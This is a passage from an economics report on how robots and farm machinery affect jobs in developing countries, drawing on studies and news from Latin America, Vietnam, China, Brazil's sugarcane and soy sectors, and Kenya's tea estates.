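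In Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, however, places with more robots did worse overall. *The impact of Robots in Latin America* (Brambilla, César and colleagues, 2023) compared 91 areas between 2004 and 2016, again using European robots as the instrument. The areas were cities in Argentina and the urban parts of states in Brazil and Mexico. An increase of 0.027 robots per 1,000 workers raised unemployment by 0.10 percentage points and the share of employees in informal jobs by 0.23 points.

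Brambilla and colleagues give 0.027 as the average yearly increase in exposure, but that looks too high. Over the twelve years, exposure rose from close to zero to 0.28 in Mexico, 0.17 in Argentina and 0.09 in Brazil. Even in Mexico, that is only about 0.023 a year. Multiplying the estimates by these levels gives a better idea of the total effect.

| | Robots per 1,000 workers in 2016 | Implied rise in unemployment | Implied rise in informal share |
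|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.28 | 1.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Argentina | 0.17 | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Brazil | 0.09 | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |

These are differences between areas, not changes in national rates. Most areas improved over the period, and those with more robots improved less.

The robots mainly replaced formal jobs, since large firms can afford robots and seldom hire informally. Young and moderately educated workers were affected most, and many of them took informal jobs or became self-employed instead of becoming unemployed. Older and highly educated people mostly kept their jobs, though wages fell for workers aged 36 to 49 in formal jobs.

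The Mexican part of this result may include export jobs lost to American robots, because an instrument based on European robots can't separate the effect of robots in the United States from that of robots in Mexico. The result also implies a very large effect, about 37 more unemployed people per robot. As in Vietnam, the estimate may partly reflect other changes in the industries that used robots.

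### Why the results differ

Indonesia is the other country where employment grew with robots. Calì and Presidente studied 22,288 manufacturing plants there between 2008 and 2015. They didn't know which plants had robots, so they estimated each plant's exposure by multiplying its industry's robot imports per 1,000 workers by the share of the plant's workers who had secondary education in 2006. Those workers were the most likely to have routine jobs that a robot could do. More exposed plants became more productive and employed more people. Employment also grew in the surrounding labour markets, including in services, and suppliers gained when their customers automated. But a smaller share of the plants' income went to workers, and the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers widened.

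There were so few robots for so many plants that most plants probably had none. The measure could therefore reflect other advantages of a better-educated workforce, such as better management, in industries that were growing anyway.

In a later paper, *Robots For Economic Development*, Calì and Presidente argue that Indonesia gained because it was at an early stage of adoption, with far fewer robots per worker than the other countries with comparable evidence. A factory gives its first robots the tasks at which machines most outperform people, such as lifting hot tyres or welding car bodies. Each later robot may displace as many workers but add less to productivity, which would shrink the scale effect.

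The evidence from Vietnam offers some support for this idea, because the estimated gain in employment grows when the districts with the most robots are left out. The evidence from Latin America does not fit, because exposed areas in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico were already falling behind even though these countries still had fewer than 0.3 robots per 1,000 workers at the end of the study.

Reliance on exports does not clearly separate the cases either. Exports probably helped Vietnam, where trade was worth 184 percent of gross domestic product in 2022, and Brazil and Argentina sell a larger part of their factory output at home. But Mexico exports most of the cars it makes, and Indonesia trades far less than Mexico relative to the size of its economy. China did worse, perhaps partly because it is the world's largest exporter and a country with a large market share has fewer rivals to take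 business from.

Foreign ownership is also a weak explanation for the difference between Vietnam and Mexico, because foreign companies own nearly all of Mexico's car plants too. In Vietnam, one more robot per 1,000 workers moved about 1.3 percent of employment from domestic private firms to foreign-owned ones, which can sell through their parent companies.

A supply of skilled workers may matter more, because a factory cannot expand much without technicians to program and repair its robots, however cheap the robots are. Between 2011 and 2020, the share of Vietnamese adults with higher education rose from 14 to 22 percent, and graduates moved to the districts where factories were automating. Giuntella and colleagues found no such movement in China. But none of the studies compared places that differed only in their supply of skills, and they cover too few countries to separate one explanation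 from another.

The studies agree more closely on who benefits. Highly educated workers gained, or at least lost less than others, in all of these countries. Ing's *Robotics and AI* describes the same division, with robots making skilled workers more productive and taking over the manual tasks of low-skilled workers.

### Would it work for garments?

Vietnam's experience provides almost no direct evidence about the garment industry, because textiles and clothing, which employed 8.8 percent of the country's workers in 2020, had hardly any robots. The four industries with the most robots were electronics, electrical equipment, plastics and cars. They employed fewer than 3 percent of workers but produced 41.5 percent of exports in 2022. Bangladesh has little electronics industry, so the same method would measure almost no exposure to robots there.

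Garment exporters share one of Vietnam's advantages. Retailers switch easily between suppliers, so a factory that lowers its price or delivers faster can win many orders. But wages in Bangladesh are so low that sewing robots would raise costs, and a shirt is worth too little for better quality to make up the difference. If robots became cheap enough to be worth installing there, factories in China and the United States could buy them too, and Bangladesh would lose some of its low-wage advantage.

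Garment factories would also need far more growth to protect their jobs, because sewing employs most of their workers. A factory that cut a line from 40 workers to 12, as Sunrise did in China, would have to sell 3.3 times as many shirts to keep everyone. One factory in Dhaka might do that by taking orders from its neighbours, but that would not help the country. To keep all its workers after the same cut, Bangladesh would have to raise its share of the world's clothing exports from about 7 percent to 23 percent if the market stayed the same size.

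Even if robots create new jobs, those jobs might not go to the people who lost the old ones. In Vietnam, job growth favoured graduates and newcomers, while formal jobs for people with only primary schooling disappeared. Many of the women who sew shirts in Dhaka have little more than primary schooling.

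## Why automated Chinese factories matter to poorer exporters

A garment factory in Dhaka has few rivals in the United States but thousands in China, so its prospects depend heavily on whether Chinese factories stop sewing as their wages rise. Economists have long expected them to. In the 1930s the Japanese economist Kaname Akamatsu charted how industries rise and decline one after another, and the curves reminded him of wild geese in flight. Later writers used the name *flying geese* for a sequence of countries. A poor country starts with work such as sewing. As its wages rise, it turns to machinery or electronics, and the sewing moves to a poorer country.

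Hanson (2020), in *Who Will Fill China's Shoes?*, followed this sequence through world exports of ten labour-intensive goods, including clothes, shoes, furniture and toys. Japan was the first to move out of this work, followed by Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, known as the Asian Tigers. The Tigers' share of these exports fell from 24.8 percent in 1988 to 4.8 percent in 2018, while China's rose from 5.7 percent in 1984 to 39.2 percent in 2013. If the pattern holds, China will be next to move out.

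### How robots can break the sequence

Suppose a Chinese shirt factory has advantages over a Bangladeshi one, such as a cloth mill next door and faster delivery, that are worth $1.20 a shirt. As before, each shirt takes 20 minutes of labour and the Bangladeshi wage is $1 an hour. At a Chinese wage of $4.60 an hour, labour costs $1.20 more per shirt in China, which offsets those advantages. If the Chinese wage rises above that, the sewing moves to Bangladesh.

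Suppose the Chinese factory can use a robot to do an hour of a worker's sewing for $3.50, which is what the $60,000 robot in the earlier example would cost if it sewed at a worker's full speed. If robots did all 20 minutes of work, the Chinese factory would pay only 83 cents more per shirt than the Bangladeshi one, so the sewing would stay in China however much workers there earned. If robots did 14 of the 20 minutes, the sewing would leave once the Chinese wage passed about $7.17 an hour. With wages rising by 5 percent a year, that would happen nine years later than without robots.

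Mayer warned more generally that if robots spread mainly in countries where manufacturing is already concentrated, those countries can keep or even expand their manufacturing, and others will find it harder to start their own.

### How fast China is leaving

Chinese wages have risen enough to test the pattern. Chinese garment workers earn about $10,000 a year, roughly five times as much as those in Bangladesh and four times as much as those in India, according to *China's Mercantilist Squeeze on Developing Countries* (Chatterjee and Subramanian, 2026). China has lost market share in clothes and shoes, but more slowly than the Tigers did. The table combines Hanson's figures with World Trade Organization data reported in Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh retains second spot in global apparel exports* and figures from shoez's *Global shoe production will remain stable in 2025*. The last column gives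 the average yearly loss as a percentage of the remaining share.

| Exporter and goods | Share of world exports | Yearly loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers, ten goods | 24.8% (1988) → 4.8% (2018) | 5.3% | Hanson |
| China, ten goods | 39.2% (2013) → 31.6% (2018) | 4.2% | Hanson |
| China, clothing | about 35% (2017) → 29.6% (2024) | 2.3% | Prothom Alo |
| China, shoes (by number of pairs) | 69.1% (2015) → 61.2% (2025) | 1.2% | shoez |

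Hanson's figure for China probably overstates the fall, because a growing part of China's exports was recorded as unclassified goods in 2017 and 2018. The share of shoes would be lower if measured by value, since Asian shoes sell for far less than European ones.

Vietnam and Bangladesh have gained most. The International Cotton Advisory Committee's *The Textiles Observer* (2026) reports that between 2006 and 2025 Bangladesh's share of knitted garment exports rose from 2.8 to 10.5 percent and Vietnam's from 1.4 to 7.7 percent, while China's fell only from 30.9 to 28.3 percent. Much of the two countries' gain came from Hong Kong, whose share fell from 9.5 percent in 2006 to less than 1 percent now. Bangladesh has overtaken China in cotton T-shirts and is the largest exporter of men's cotton trousers. Some caution is needed with Bangladesh's official figures, because its export agency counted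 $22.6 billion more in exports than its tax authority did for the fiscal years 2021 to 2023.

Other countries have gained much less. Hanson found that India's share of the ten goods rose by little more than half a percentage point between 2000 and 2018, while Pakistan's stayed flat and Indonesia's fell. A group of 26 smaller exporters, including Ethiopia, Kenya, Madagascar and Lesotho, together had a 2.5 percent share. Hanson concluded that no country, or group of countries, was ready to become the next China.

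### China keeps the cloth

China's share of world clothing exports fell in 2024 to its lowest since 2010, while its share of yarn and fabric exports rose to 43.3 percent, according to India's World, an Indian foreign affairs magazine. ICAC figures, which combine cloth and garments, show China's share rising from 24.6 percent in 2006 to 32.0 percent in 2025.

Spinning and weaving were mechanised long ago and need few workers, so high wages matter less there than in sewing. China has kept these stages, while sewing, which still needs many workers, has moved to lower-wage countries. Vietnam, for example, sews a great deal of cloth that it does not make. Foreign value added, mostly Chinese, makes up 44 percent of its clothing exports, compared with 21 percent of India's.

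Those machines are not industrial robots, and robots can explain little of China's strong position in clothing exports so far. Most of China's new robots go to the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries. Hanson found hardly any sign of a surge in labour-saving technology in clothing and shoe production. In 2010 China's clothing and textile industries had only 30 percent as much capital per worker as its electronics industry.

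Sewing robots could change this, but not quickly. Even if Aitu's new plant built 10,000 robots a year and they all ran around the clock, the robots built each year would do the work of only about 18,000 sewing workers. Bangladesh's garment industry alone employs about 4 million people.

Robots matter more in the industries that already have them. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an automated Chang'an plant that makes cars for 20 percent less than traditional methods. A gap of that size threatens carmaking in Thailand or Mexico. In electronics, however, Chinese companies have moved assembly to Vietnam and its neighbours despite automation, while keeping research and advanced components at home.

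### The dispute over crowding out

Chatterjee and Subramanian argue that China still has a far larger share of this trade than its income and workforce justify, and that this blocks poor countries' route to industrialising. They call this the "China squeeze". They measure exports by value added, the part of the price that a country's own workers and capital create, so a shirt sewn in Vietnam from Chinese cloth counts partly as Chinese. Among low- and middle-income countries, China's share of value-added exports of clothes, textiles, leather and shoes was about 64 percent in both 2013 and 2023.

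One benchmark for China's share of exports is its share of the workforce. China has about 28 percent of these countries' working-age people, so by this benchmark the other 36 percentage points of its export share, worth $110 billion in 2022, count as excess. The excess grew from 33 points in 2013 because China's share of the workforce shrank while its share of exports stayed the same.

This benchmark assumes that a worker adds the same value everywhere. If a Chinese worker instead adds about 4.6 times as much as the average worker in the other countries, China's 28 percent of the workers produce 64 percent of the value. The wage gaps with Bangladesh and India are about that large. High output per worker could therefore account for much of the excess, but the calculation cannot show whether that output comes from machines, skill or more expensive products.

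Their other benchmark is the early 1960s, when today's rich countries were as rich as China is now. Those countries' share of world exports of these goods was no smaller than China's is today, but countries then traded much less of what they made. Chatterjee and Subramanian illustrate the difference with invented figures for textiles. If Europe had 60 percent of exports when 15 percent of the world's textiles were traded across borders, its exports met 9 percent of world demand. If China has 50 percent of exports when 45 percent are traded, its exports meet 22.5 percent. Their actual estimates, adjusted in this way, are 8 percent for the rich countries then and 27 percent for China now.

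They turn this gap into $140 billion of excess exports, and take its closeness to the other benchmark, $110 billion, as support for both figures. However, the gap is a share of world spending, and they multiply it by world exports, which are smaller. Multiplying it by spending would give a larger number, so the two benchmarks agree partly by accident. The result also depends on the adjustment, without which China does not stand out from its predecessors.

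The paper puts the lost jobs at tens of millions in one passage and hundreds of millions in another. Only the lower figure is plausible. If a worker in a poorer country adds $5,000 of value a year, $110 billion would support 22 million jobs. ICAC estimates that textiles and clothing employ just over 90 million people worldwide.

China's government and state media rejected the argument. *China reshaping, not squeezing, global industrialization* (2026), a *China Daily* article republished by China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), argues that a country's number of workers is a poor guide to how much it should export, because orders also depend on ports, electricity and suppliers. This is a fair criticism of the workforce benchmark. The article adds that China increasingly sells other countries the means to manufacture. Intermediate goods rose from 42 percent of its exports in 2015 to 46 percent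 in 2025, and consumer goods fell from 37 to 31 percent.

That shift helps some producers in poorer countries and hurts others. Cheap Chinese fabric makes Vietnamese shirt factories more competitive but makes it harder for Vietnam to start weaving. Producers who sell in their home markets also face competition from cheap Chinese goods. The German development magazine D+C reports that Chinese exports to Africa grew by 25.8 percent in 2025, and that local textile firms and makers of basic machinery are among those under strain.

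### Currency, subsidies, suppliers and tariffs

Several other causes could explain why China keeps so much low-wage work, including its currency. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that the renminbi is undervalued by about 16 percent. On a $6 shirt, that is worth up to 96 cents to a Chinese factory, and less if the factory pays for cotton or polyester in dollars. Labour costs about $4 an hour in China ($10,000 a year) and $1 an hour in Bangladesh, which adds $1 to the labour cost of a shirt made in China. The undervalued currency could offset nearly all of that disadvantage.

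Chatterjee and Subramanian note that China's share of these exports fell for several years after 2014, when the state was buying less foreign currency, and recovered after 2019, when it bought more. They call this evidence suggestive, which is a fair description because it rests on one fall and one rise. A weak currency also cannot explain why China held on to cloth production but let sewing go, because it makes both cheaper for foreign buyers.

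Subsidies are a weaker explanation. The IMF put four kinds of industrial support at about 4 percent of China's gross domestic product in 2023, but labour-intensive industries seem to have received relatively little of it. Supplier networks are a better explanation. A factory in Guangdong can buy buttons, zips and dyed cloth within a day, while one in Ethiopia may wait weeks for them to arrive by sea. Hanson points out that no single firm gains by leaving such a cluster, even if the whole industry would be better off elsewhere.

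Tariffs can shift orders between countries much faster than wages do. China's share of American clothing imports fell from 20.8 percent in 2024 to 13.7 percent in 2025, after the United States raised its tariffs, according to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh's share in US apparel market rises to 10.53%*. Vietnam became the largest supplier. China's share of American wooden furniture imports fell from 15.7 percent in the first eight months of 2024 to 10.4 percent in the same months of 2025, while Vietnam's rose to 45.3 percent, VnEconomy (2026) reported.

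In the European Union, which did not raise its tariffs in this way, China's share of clothing imports rose by 0.9 percentage points to 29.7 percent in the first ten months of 2025, according to the Chinese trade site Texleader. Chinese factories lost market share in the United States and gained it in the EU while using the same machines, so technology cannot explain the difference. Bangladesh won orders in the United States but faced more competition in Europe, its largest market. Hossain (2026), in *Bangladesh apparel prices drop nearly 4% in EU amid weak demand*, reported that the average price of clothes entering the EU fell by 10.3 percent in 2025.

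### Foreign robots and China's own exports

Automation abroad also affects China's exports. *Global Production Automation and China's Export Adjustment* (2026), an article in *The World Economy*, used customs records from 2010 to 2016 to measure exports by each industry in each Chinese city. With an instrument for foreign robot use, it found that robots in developed market economies reduced these exports. The effect was stronger in industries that used many robots, bought more of their inputs from other industries, or had low international trade costs. Foreign robots also made it harder for Chinese exporters to enter new markets.

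This matches the findings for Mexico and suggests that even an exporter with China's suppliers and scale can lose work to robots in its customers' countries. Robots in countries that compete with China and have similar endowments had no significant effect on China's exports, according to the article. That result may not apply to Bangladesh's competition with China, because China's rivals had few robots in those years, while China now has about 2 million. A direct test would compare robot growth in each Chinese industry with other countries' sales of the same goods in shared markets, but none of these studies does this.

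### Factory jobs that peak early

Even if China did leave, poorer countries might not get as many factory jobs as their predecessors. As countries grow richer, manufacturing's share of employment usually rises, peaks and then falls. *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), by the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik, found that the share now peaks at a lower level and while countries are poorer. It peaked in Britain, Sweden and Italy when income per person was around $14,000 in 1990 dollars, but seems to have peaked in India and many African countries at around $700. Countries that peaked after 1990 had roughly 40 percent of the income per person that earlier ones had at their peaks.

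In Rodrik's explanation, labour-saving methods in richer countries made factory goods cheaper, and poorer countries that opened to trade had to accept those prices. Their own factories had not become equally productive, so many could not compete. Latin America did worst, while Asian countries and exporters of manufactures largely escaped. Most of this happened before industrial robots were common, but robots in Chinese factories could lower prices further and make the problem worse.

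Other researchers reply that manufacturing employment in poorer countries has held up. Mayer calculated that manufacturing's share of employment in developing countries rose by 0.8 percentage points between 1995 and 2014, to 13.3 percent. Excluding China, the rise was 0.2 points. The share rose by one point in Africa, to 6.9 percent, and fell by 1.2 points in Latin America and the Caribbean.

Both findings can be true, because Rodrik looks at individual countries while Mayer adds up the workers in all of them. For example, manufacturing's share of employment might fall from 15 to 10 percent in a country with 10 million workers and rise from 12 to 13 percent in one with 100 million. The average of the two shares would fall from 13.5 to 11.5 percent, but the share of all workers in manufacturing would rise from 12.3 to 12.7 percent, even though the smaller country had lost a third of its manufacturing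 jobs. Mayer cites research by Nobuya Haraguchi and others that found such a shift towards populous countries.

Mayer also cites two studies which found that China's opening in the 1990s did not, on average, greatly reduce manufacturing's share in other developing countries. This is evidence against a squeeze on poorer exporters, but China's share of labour-intensive exports was still far below its later peak at that time.

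### Large African factories that hire few people

*Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle* (2021), by Xinshen Diao, Mia Ellis, Margaret McMillan and Dani Rodrik, identifies a further problem behind Africa's rising share of factory jobs. It follows manufacturing firms in Tanzania from 2008 to 2016 and in Ethiopia from 1996 to 2017. Large firms became more productive but added few workers. Most new workers joined small firms, whose productivity did not grow.

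The large firms used about as much machinery per worker as firms in the much richer Czech Republic, far more than one would expect in such poor countries. Diao and her colleagues attribute this to the machines available, most of which are designed for high-wage countries. A firm that wants to match imported goods on quality and price may have no cheaper option than to use them. An Ethiopian bottling plant, for example, cannot buy a modern line that needs 200 people. If Chinese factories automate further and offer better goods at lower prices, more African firms could have to choose between hiring many people and being able to compete.

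The evidence covers only two countries, and technology may not be the whole explanation. Tax breaks on imported machines, cheap loans for large firms and shortages of experienced supervisors would also lead a company to buy equipment instead of hiring.

Chinese investment in Africa has not created many jobs for its size either. *How 'China Squeeze' Narrative Was Manufactured* (2026), a reply to Chatterjee and Subramanian in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites 33 Chinese-backed industrial and trade zones in Africa as proof that China is "building a ladder". The zones have attracted more than $13 billion in investment and created 90,000 direct jobs. That is over $144,000 per job, and fewer than one job for every thousand manufacturing workers in China.

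## What farm machines do to workers in crop-exporting countries

Poorer countries also export crops, and farms began replacing field workers with machines long before factories used robots. Whether a machine can do the work depends as much on the crop as on local wages.

### Why some crops still need hands

A factory robot can run all year, while a harvester stands idle once the crop is in. If the $60,000 robot from the sewing example worked 1,000 hours a year instead of 6,000, its purchase price alone would come to $25 for each hour of human work it replaced, rather than about $4. Farmers can seldom use a harvester for other work in the idle months, because a machine built to cut cane, for example, can't pick apples. Fields are also harder for machines to work in than factories. A conveyor brings each part to the same spot, while a farm machine has to cross mud, stones and slopes to reach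 fruit that hangs in a different place on every plant.

For decades, machines have harvested grain, cotton and canning tomatoes, because most of each crop is ready at once. A combine harvester cuts the whole field in one pass. Rough handling does little harm, since mills, gins and canneries break the crop up anyway. Breeders helped by developing tomatoes that ripen together and have tough skins.

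The berries on a strawberry plant ripen over weeks or months, so pickers return every few days to take the red ones and leave the green ones. Bruised berries are hard to sell. Apples and many other tree fruits also bruise, and they hang behind leaves and branches. For the best tea, workers pluck only the bud and the two youngest leaves of each shoot, but a machine shears off everything above a set height, including coarse leaves.

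### Sugar cane in Brazil

A machine can cut sugarcane roughly because mills crush it anyway. Yet in 2006, people still cut about 60 percent of the cane in São Paulo, the state that grows most of Brazil's crop. Hand cutting stayed cheap because growers burned the leaves off each field before the harvest, which let a worker cut two or three times as much in a day (Baccarin 2019, *Efeitos ambientais, sociais e econômicos de mudanças tecnológicas recentes na cana-de-açúcar*).

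Smoke from burning cane fields harmed people in nearby towns. In 2002 São Paulo passed a law to end burning by 2021 on most land, and by 2031 on small farms and land too steep for machines. In 2007 the mills' association agreed with the state to bring these dates forward to 2014 and 2017. Rising wages, high ethanol prices and generous lending by a state bank also gave the mills reason to buy harvesters. Harvesters can also work through the night, which spreads their cost over more hours and suits mills that run around the clock and can't store cut cane for more than a day or two.

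The association's technical director said that each machine replaced 90 workers a day and cut cane 25 percent more cheaply, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *Mechanical sugar harvest increases unemployment in Brazil* (2008). State records suggest a lower figure over a whole year, with São Paulo losing about 53 unskilled cane jobs for each machine added between 2007 and 2017. Companies in the agreement and their contractors had about 3,700 harvesters in 2017, some 2,300 more than the companies alone owned in 2007. Both figures for jobs replaced can be correct, because cutters worked only part of the year and some machines cut cane on newly planted land.

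The table gives Baccarin's counts of formal jobs in the state's sugar and ethanol companies, as monthly averages.

| Type of work | 2007 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled cane work | 178,510 | 55,530 | −69% |
| Operating farm machines | 24,279 | 41,517 | +71% |
| Mill work | 40,186 | 42,609 | +6% |
| Office, transport and support | 61,637 | 89,502 | +45% |
| All jobs, including small groups not listed | 316,122 | 239,784 | −24% |

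The growing occupations added about two jobs for every five that unskilled cane workers lost, and many of the new jobs needed skills that cutters lacked. An industry programme trained about 20,000 people between 2009 and 2012, roughly as many as the machine operators the mills hired but far fewer than the cutters they let go.

Cane cutters breathed soot, and some worked until they fainted because they were paid by the amount they cut. But the job paid better than most farm work, and people with little schooling could get it. Across Brazil, the industry's jobs for people with at most five years of schooling fell by 60 percent between 2008 and 2016, while jobs for those with ten years or more rose by 22 percent, according to figures in Moraes and Gilio (2026), *Socioeconomic Effects of Proalcool*.

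Moraes and Gilio also used employment records to track what happened to workers. Of every 100 people who did farm work for the sugarcane industry in 2008, 58 had no formal job in 2016, though some of them had probably retired or found informal work. Another 21 had a formal job in a different industry, 17 were still in cane farming, and 4 had moved to the sugarcane industry's mills or offices. Machines were not the only cause, since Brazil was in a deep recession in 2016, and about 30 percent of the industry's mill and office workers had also left formal employment.

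*Industrializing Agriculture* (Costa, Lima Filho and Nunes, 2025) gives a much more positive account of mechanisation in São Paulo. It compared 393 municipalities between 2000 and 2010, using the slope of the land as an instrument for mechanisation because harvesters work poorly on hillsides. An increase of one standard deviation in mechanisation raised employment in farm-linked manufacturing by 3.5 percentage points, mostly among unskilled workers. Other industries did not absorb the workers. Poverty fell by 14 percent and household incomes rose by 19 percent, although *How São Paulo's sugarcane burning ban drove economic and social development* (Mansur and Galvão, 2026) estimated the rise in income at only about 6 percent.

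These gains may owe a lot to the ethanol boom. Flat land suits harvesters, but it also attracts new cane fields and mills, so some of the factory jobs might have come without mechanisation. The boom later ended. Companies opened 82 mills in south-central Brazil and closed 12 in the four seasons to 2010/11, but opened 11 and closed 62 over the next six seasons.

A comparison within São Paulo also misses many of the people who lost work, because about 70 percent of the cutters came from other states. In Princesa Isabel, a town of 19,000 in the dry north-east, 2,500 to 3,000 people took buses south each year to cut cane. This work was the town's largest source of income after the public sector. When the migrants stopped coming, São Paulo's unemployment figures didn't rise, but the town lost the money they used to send home.

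Machines now harvest 92.4 percent of Brazil's sugar cane, though only 27 percent in the north-east. Formal jobs in the industry fell from 1.28 million in 2008 to about 750,000 in 2024, and most of the decline had happened by 2016. Small growers have also struggled, because a harvester needs about 1,200 hectares of cane a season to be fully used. The average independent grower in São Paulo had 56 hectares in 2007/08, so most had to rent a machine, share one or let the mill do the cutting.

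### Tea in Kenya

Kenya exports more black tea than any other country, much of it for tea bags, where uniform young leaves matter less. Companies have been replacing hand-pickers with machines on the large estates around Kericho, in western Kenya, since the 2000s. The plantation workers' union sued Unilever in 2010 to stop the replacement, but about ten years later the High Court ruled that the company could use the machines, as Nation's *Tea pickers lose battle to machines* reported.

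One tea-plucking machine can pick 400 kilograms a day, according to The Standard's *Man vs machine*. A person typically picks 30 to 50 kilograms, so the machine does the work of roughly 8 to 13 people, minus the crew that runs it. Some machines must replace many more people, because they cost too much for a company to buy if they picked only 400 kilograms a day. After protesters destroyed nine machines in May 2023, the growers' association put the damage at 170 million shillings ($1.2 million), or about 19 million shillings each, according to Semafor's *Kenya's tea pickers are destroying the machines replacing them* (2023). Hand-pickers around Mount Kenya earn 13 to 17 shillings a kilogram, as Ndung'u reports in *How East African tea-picking labour rescued Mt Kenya*. At those wages, a machine that picked 400 kilograms a day would save about 6,000 shillings a day and take more than ten years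 to earn back 19 million.

Most of the people who lost work were women. The union estimates that 30,000 women lost their jobs in five years and 75,000 remained, according to The Fuller Project's *Women workers at high risk from automation*. The income of one picker who kept her job fell from $150 to $80 a month. Tea companies, however, said in The Standard's *Multinational tea firms go easy on mechanisation amid conservation bid* that machines replaced only workers who left voluntarily. Even if that is true, the estates have fewer jobs for the next generation.

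Nobody seems to have tracked the dismissed tea pickers as Brazil's records track cane workers. The Standard's *Shrinking towns as tea-picking machines take up manual jobs* describes an exodus from the estates of Nandi County that also left local shops with fewer customers. The Fuller Project found that some women turned to sex work. Tea factories were unlikely to hire many of the others, because machines harvest the same leaf that people used to pick, so the factories have no more tea to process. Machines do pick coarser leaf, which creates some extra sorting work.

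Between one and three people died in the 2023 protests, depending on the report. Afterwards the union persuaded the estates to limit machines to 65 percent of the harvest. The Fuller Project reported that people were picking only about 30 percent by hand at the time, so keeping the promise would have raised the hand-picked share to 35 percent, an increase of about a sixth.

Browns, a Sri Lankan company, has since taken over estates from James Finlay Kenya and Ekaterra. In 2025 it planned to lay off more than 2,000 workers, according to Business Daily's *Uproar as Sri Lanka's Browns plans layoff of 2,000 workers in Kenya*. In The Standard's *Tea Workers in Kericho, Bomet and Nandi reject Browns Tea Plantation outsourcing*, union leaders said that the company had already pushed 3,000 of its 10,000 employees into early retirement and planned to hand operations to contractors. A limit on machines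 doesn't protect pickers from losing union jobs to outsourcing.

### Soy in Brazil

The best evidence that farm workers can move into industry comes from Brazil's adoption of genetically engineered soy. The soy survives a weedkiller that kills the weeds around it, so farmers no longer need to plough fields to remove weeds before planting, and they can spray less often. Brazil legalised the seed in 2003, and by the 2011–2012 harvest it covered 85 percent of the country's soy area.

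Soy farms needed 29 workers per 1,000 hectares in 1996 and 17 in 2006, according to *Agricultural Productivity and Structural Transformation* (Bustos, Caprettini and Ponticelli, 2016). The area of soy almost doubled, so these figures imply that total soy employment rose slightly, but a household survey shows that it fell. Much of the displacement probably happened where soy replaced other crops. A farm that switched 1,000 hectares from cereals to soy in 2006 needed about 78 fewer workers.

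To measure the seed's effect on local factories, Bustos and colleagues used estimates of how much soy each municipality's soil and climate could yield with traditional and with modern methods. Farmers adopted the new seed faster where the gap between the two yields was larger, and neither soil nor climate depends on local factories. Comparing places with more and less soy could mislead, because a factory boom might raise wages and lead farmers to choose a crop that needs few workers.

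Where the gap was larger, people moved from farming into manufacturing. A 1 percent rise in farm output per worker cut farming's share of employment by 0.16 percentage points and raised manufacturing's by about as much. In an average municipality, with 38 percent of workers in farming and 10 percent in manufacturing, a 10 percent rise would lower farming's share to 36.4 percent and raise manufacturing's to 11.6 percent. About a third of the adjustment came from people leaving the municipality.

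Factory wages fell in these places. This supports the explanation that workers moved to factories because farms needed fewer of them, since a factory boom would have pushed wages up. It also means that existing factory workers earned less, unless average pay fell only because the newcomers were less skilled.

Maize had the opposite effect. Brazilian farmers learned to grow a second maize crop each year on the same land, which is like having more land and so requires more workers. In municipalities suited to this method, farming became more labour-intensive and manufacturing employment fell.

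The researchers' model explains when a labour-saving method will release workers. If σ measures how easily farmers can substitute labour for land, and Γ is labour's share of the value of the harvest, farms need fewer workers when

σ < 1 − Γ.

When each soy worker can tend twice as much land but the farm stays the same size, half the workers have little to do. If farmers could easily turn extra labour into a bigger harvest, they would keep those workers and might hire more.

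Later studies found that soy both helped and harmed industry. In *Capital Accumulation and Structural Transformation*, Bustos, Garber and Ponticelli (2020) found that savings from soy profits financed manufacturing. But in *Industrialization without Innovation*, Bustos, Castro-Vincenzi and colleagues found that most of the workers no longer needed on farms were unskilled and moved into the industries that needed the least skill. Manufacturing productivity then grew more slowly in the regions that gained most from soy.

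### When nobody else is hiring

The soy model assumes that factories can hire any number of people at the same wage. Brazil came fairly close to that in the 2000s. Between 2003 and 2014, unemployment in greater São Paulo fell from 9 percent to below 3 percent, while real earnings rose by 37 percent. In a country without growing factories, the same seed would still save labour, but the displaced workers would have to leave, take informal work or compete for the remaining farm jobs.

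Farms sometimes mechanise after other jobs have become available nearby. Caunedo, Felix and Manysheva (2025), in *The Origins of Structural Transformation*, studied what happened in Brazil between 1986 and 2017 when large non-farm employers arrived in an area. Local wages rose, people left farm work, and farms merged and bought machines. Mechanisation does little harm to workers in such a place because they already have better jobs to go to.

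Kericho had no such boom. Large factories in Tanzania and Ethiopia became more productive but added few workers. If Kenya's are similar, they can't employ tens of thousands of tea pickers. Many pickers are women with homes and children near the estates, so it is harder for them to move to another region for work.

### Picking robots in rich countries

Workers in exporting countries could also lose their jobs to machines on farms in importing countries. Mexico sells strawberries to the United States partly because picking them costs much less in Mexico. A robot that picked strawberries cheaply in California could reduce that advantage, just as a sewing robot could reduce the advantage of countries that export shirts.

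The robots are improving, but most are still in trials. In 2025 a research robot at Washington State University picked 74 percent of ripe strawberries when a fan blew the leaves aside and 58 percent without the fan, according to the university's *Researchers design robot that can pick hidden strawberries*. It took 20 seconds to pick each berry. A person takes five or six seconds, and the robot's arm is too expensive and delicate for farm use, according to ASME's *Strawberry Picking Using AI Vision, Silicone Fingers, and a Fan*. Even with the fan, the robot leaves about a quarter of the ripe berries, which rot unless a person follows to pick them. SHIVAA, a German strawberry robot, had its first field trial in August 2025, according to DFKI's *Robots in strawberry fields*.

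Commercial machines are much faster. The Israeli company DailyRobotics planned to launch a two-armed strawberry picker in California in April 2026. The robot picked about 30 kilograms an hour in the field, and one operator could supervise up to eight machines, according to Bueno (2025), *DailyRobotics prepares to launch strawberry harvesting robot in California*. In AgFunderNews' *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race with robot that can pick 2–3x faster*, the company claims that the robot picks two to three times as fast as a person. If a berry weighs 25 grams, a person who takes five or six seconds to pick each one picks 15 to 18 kilograms an hour, so the robot was nearly twice as fast. It would reach three times human speed only if it picked 50 kilograms an hour, which the company considers possible with better software.

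Slow picking has been a problem with other fruit too. Abundant Robotics, whose machine sucked apples off trees, closed after failing to make it profitable. The Gr0ve attributes the failure to the machine's speed of about one apple a second. Its claim that skilled people pick three to five a second is not believable, because that would be two to three tonnes an hour. A review by Washington State University (2025) found that speed, reliability and cost still hold back fruit-picking prototypes.

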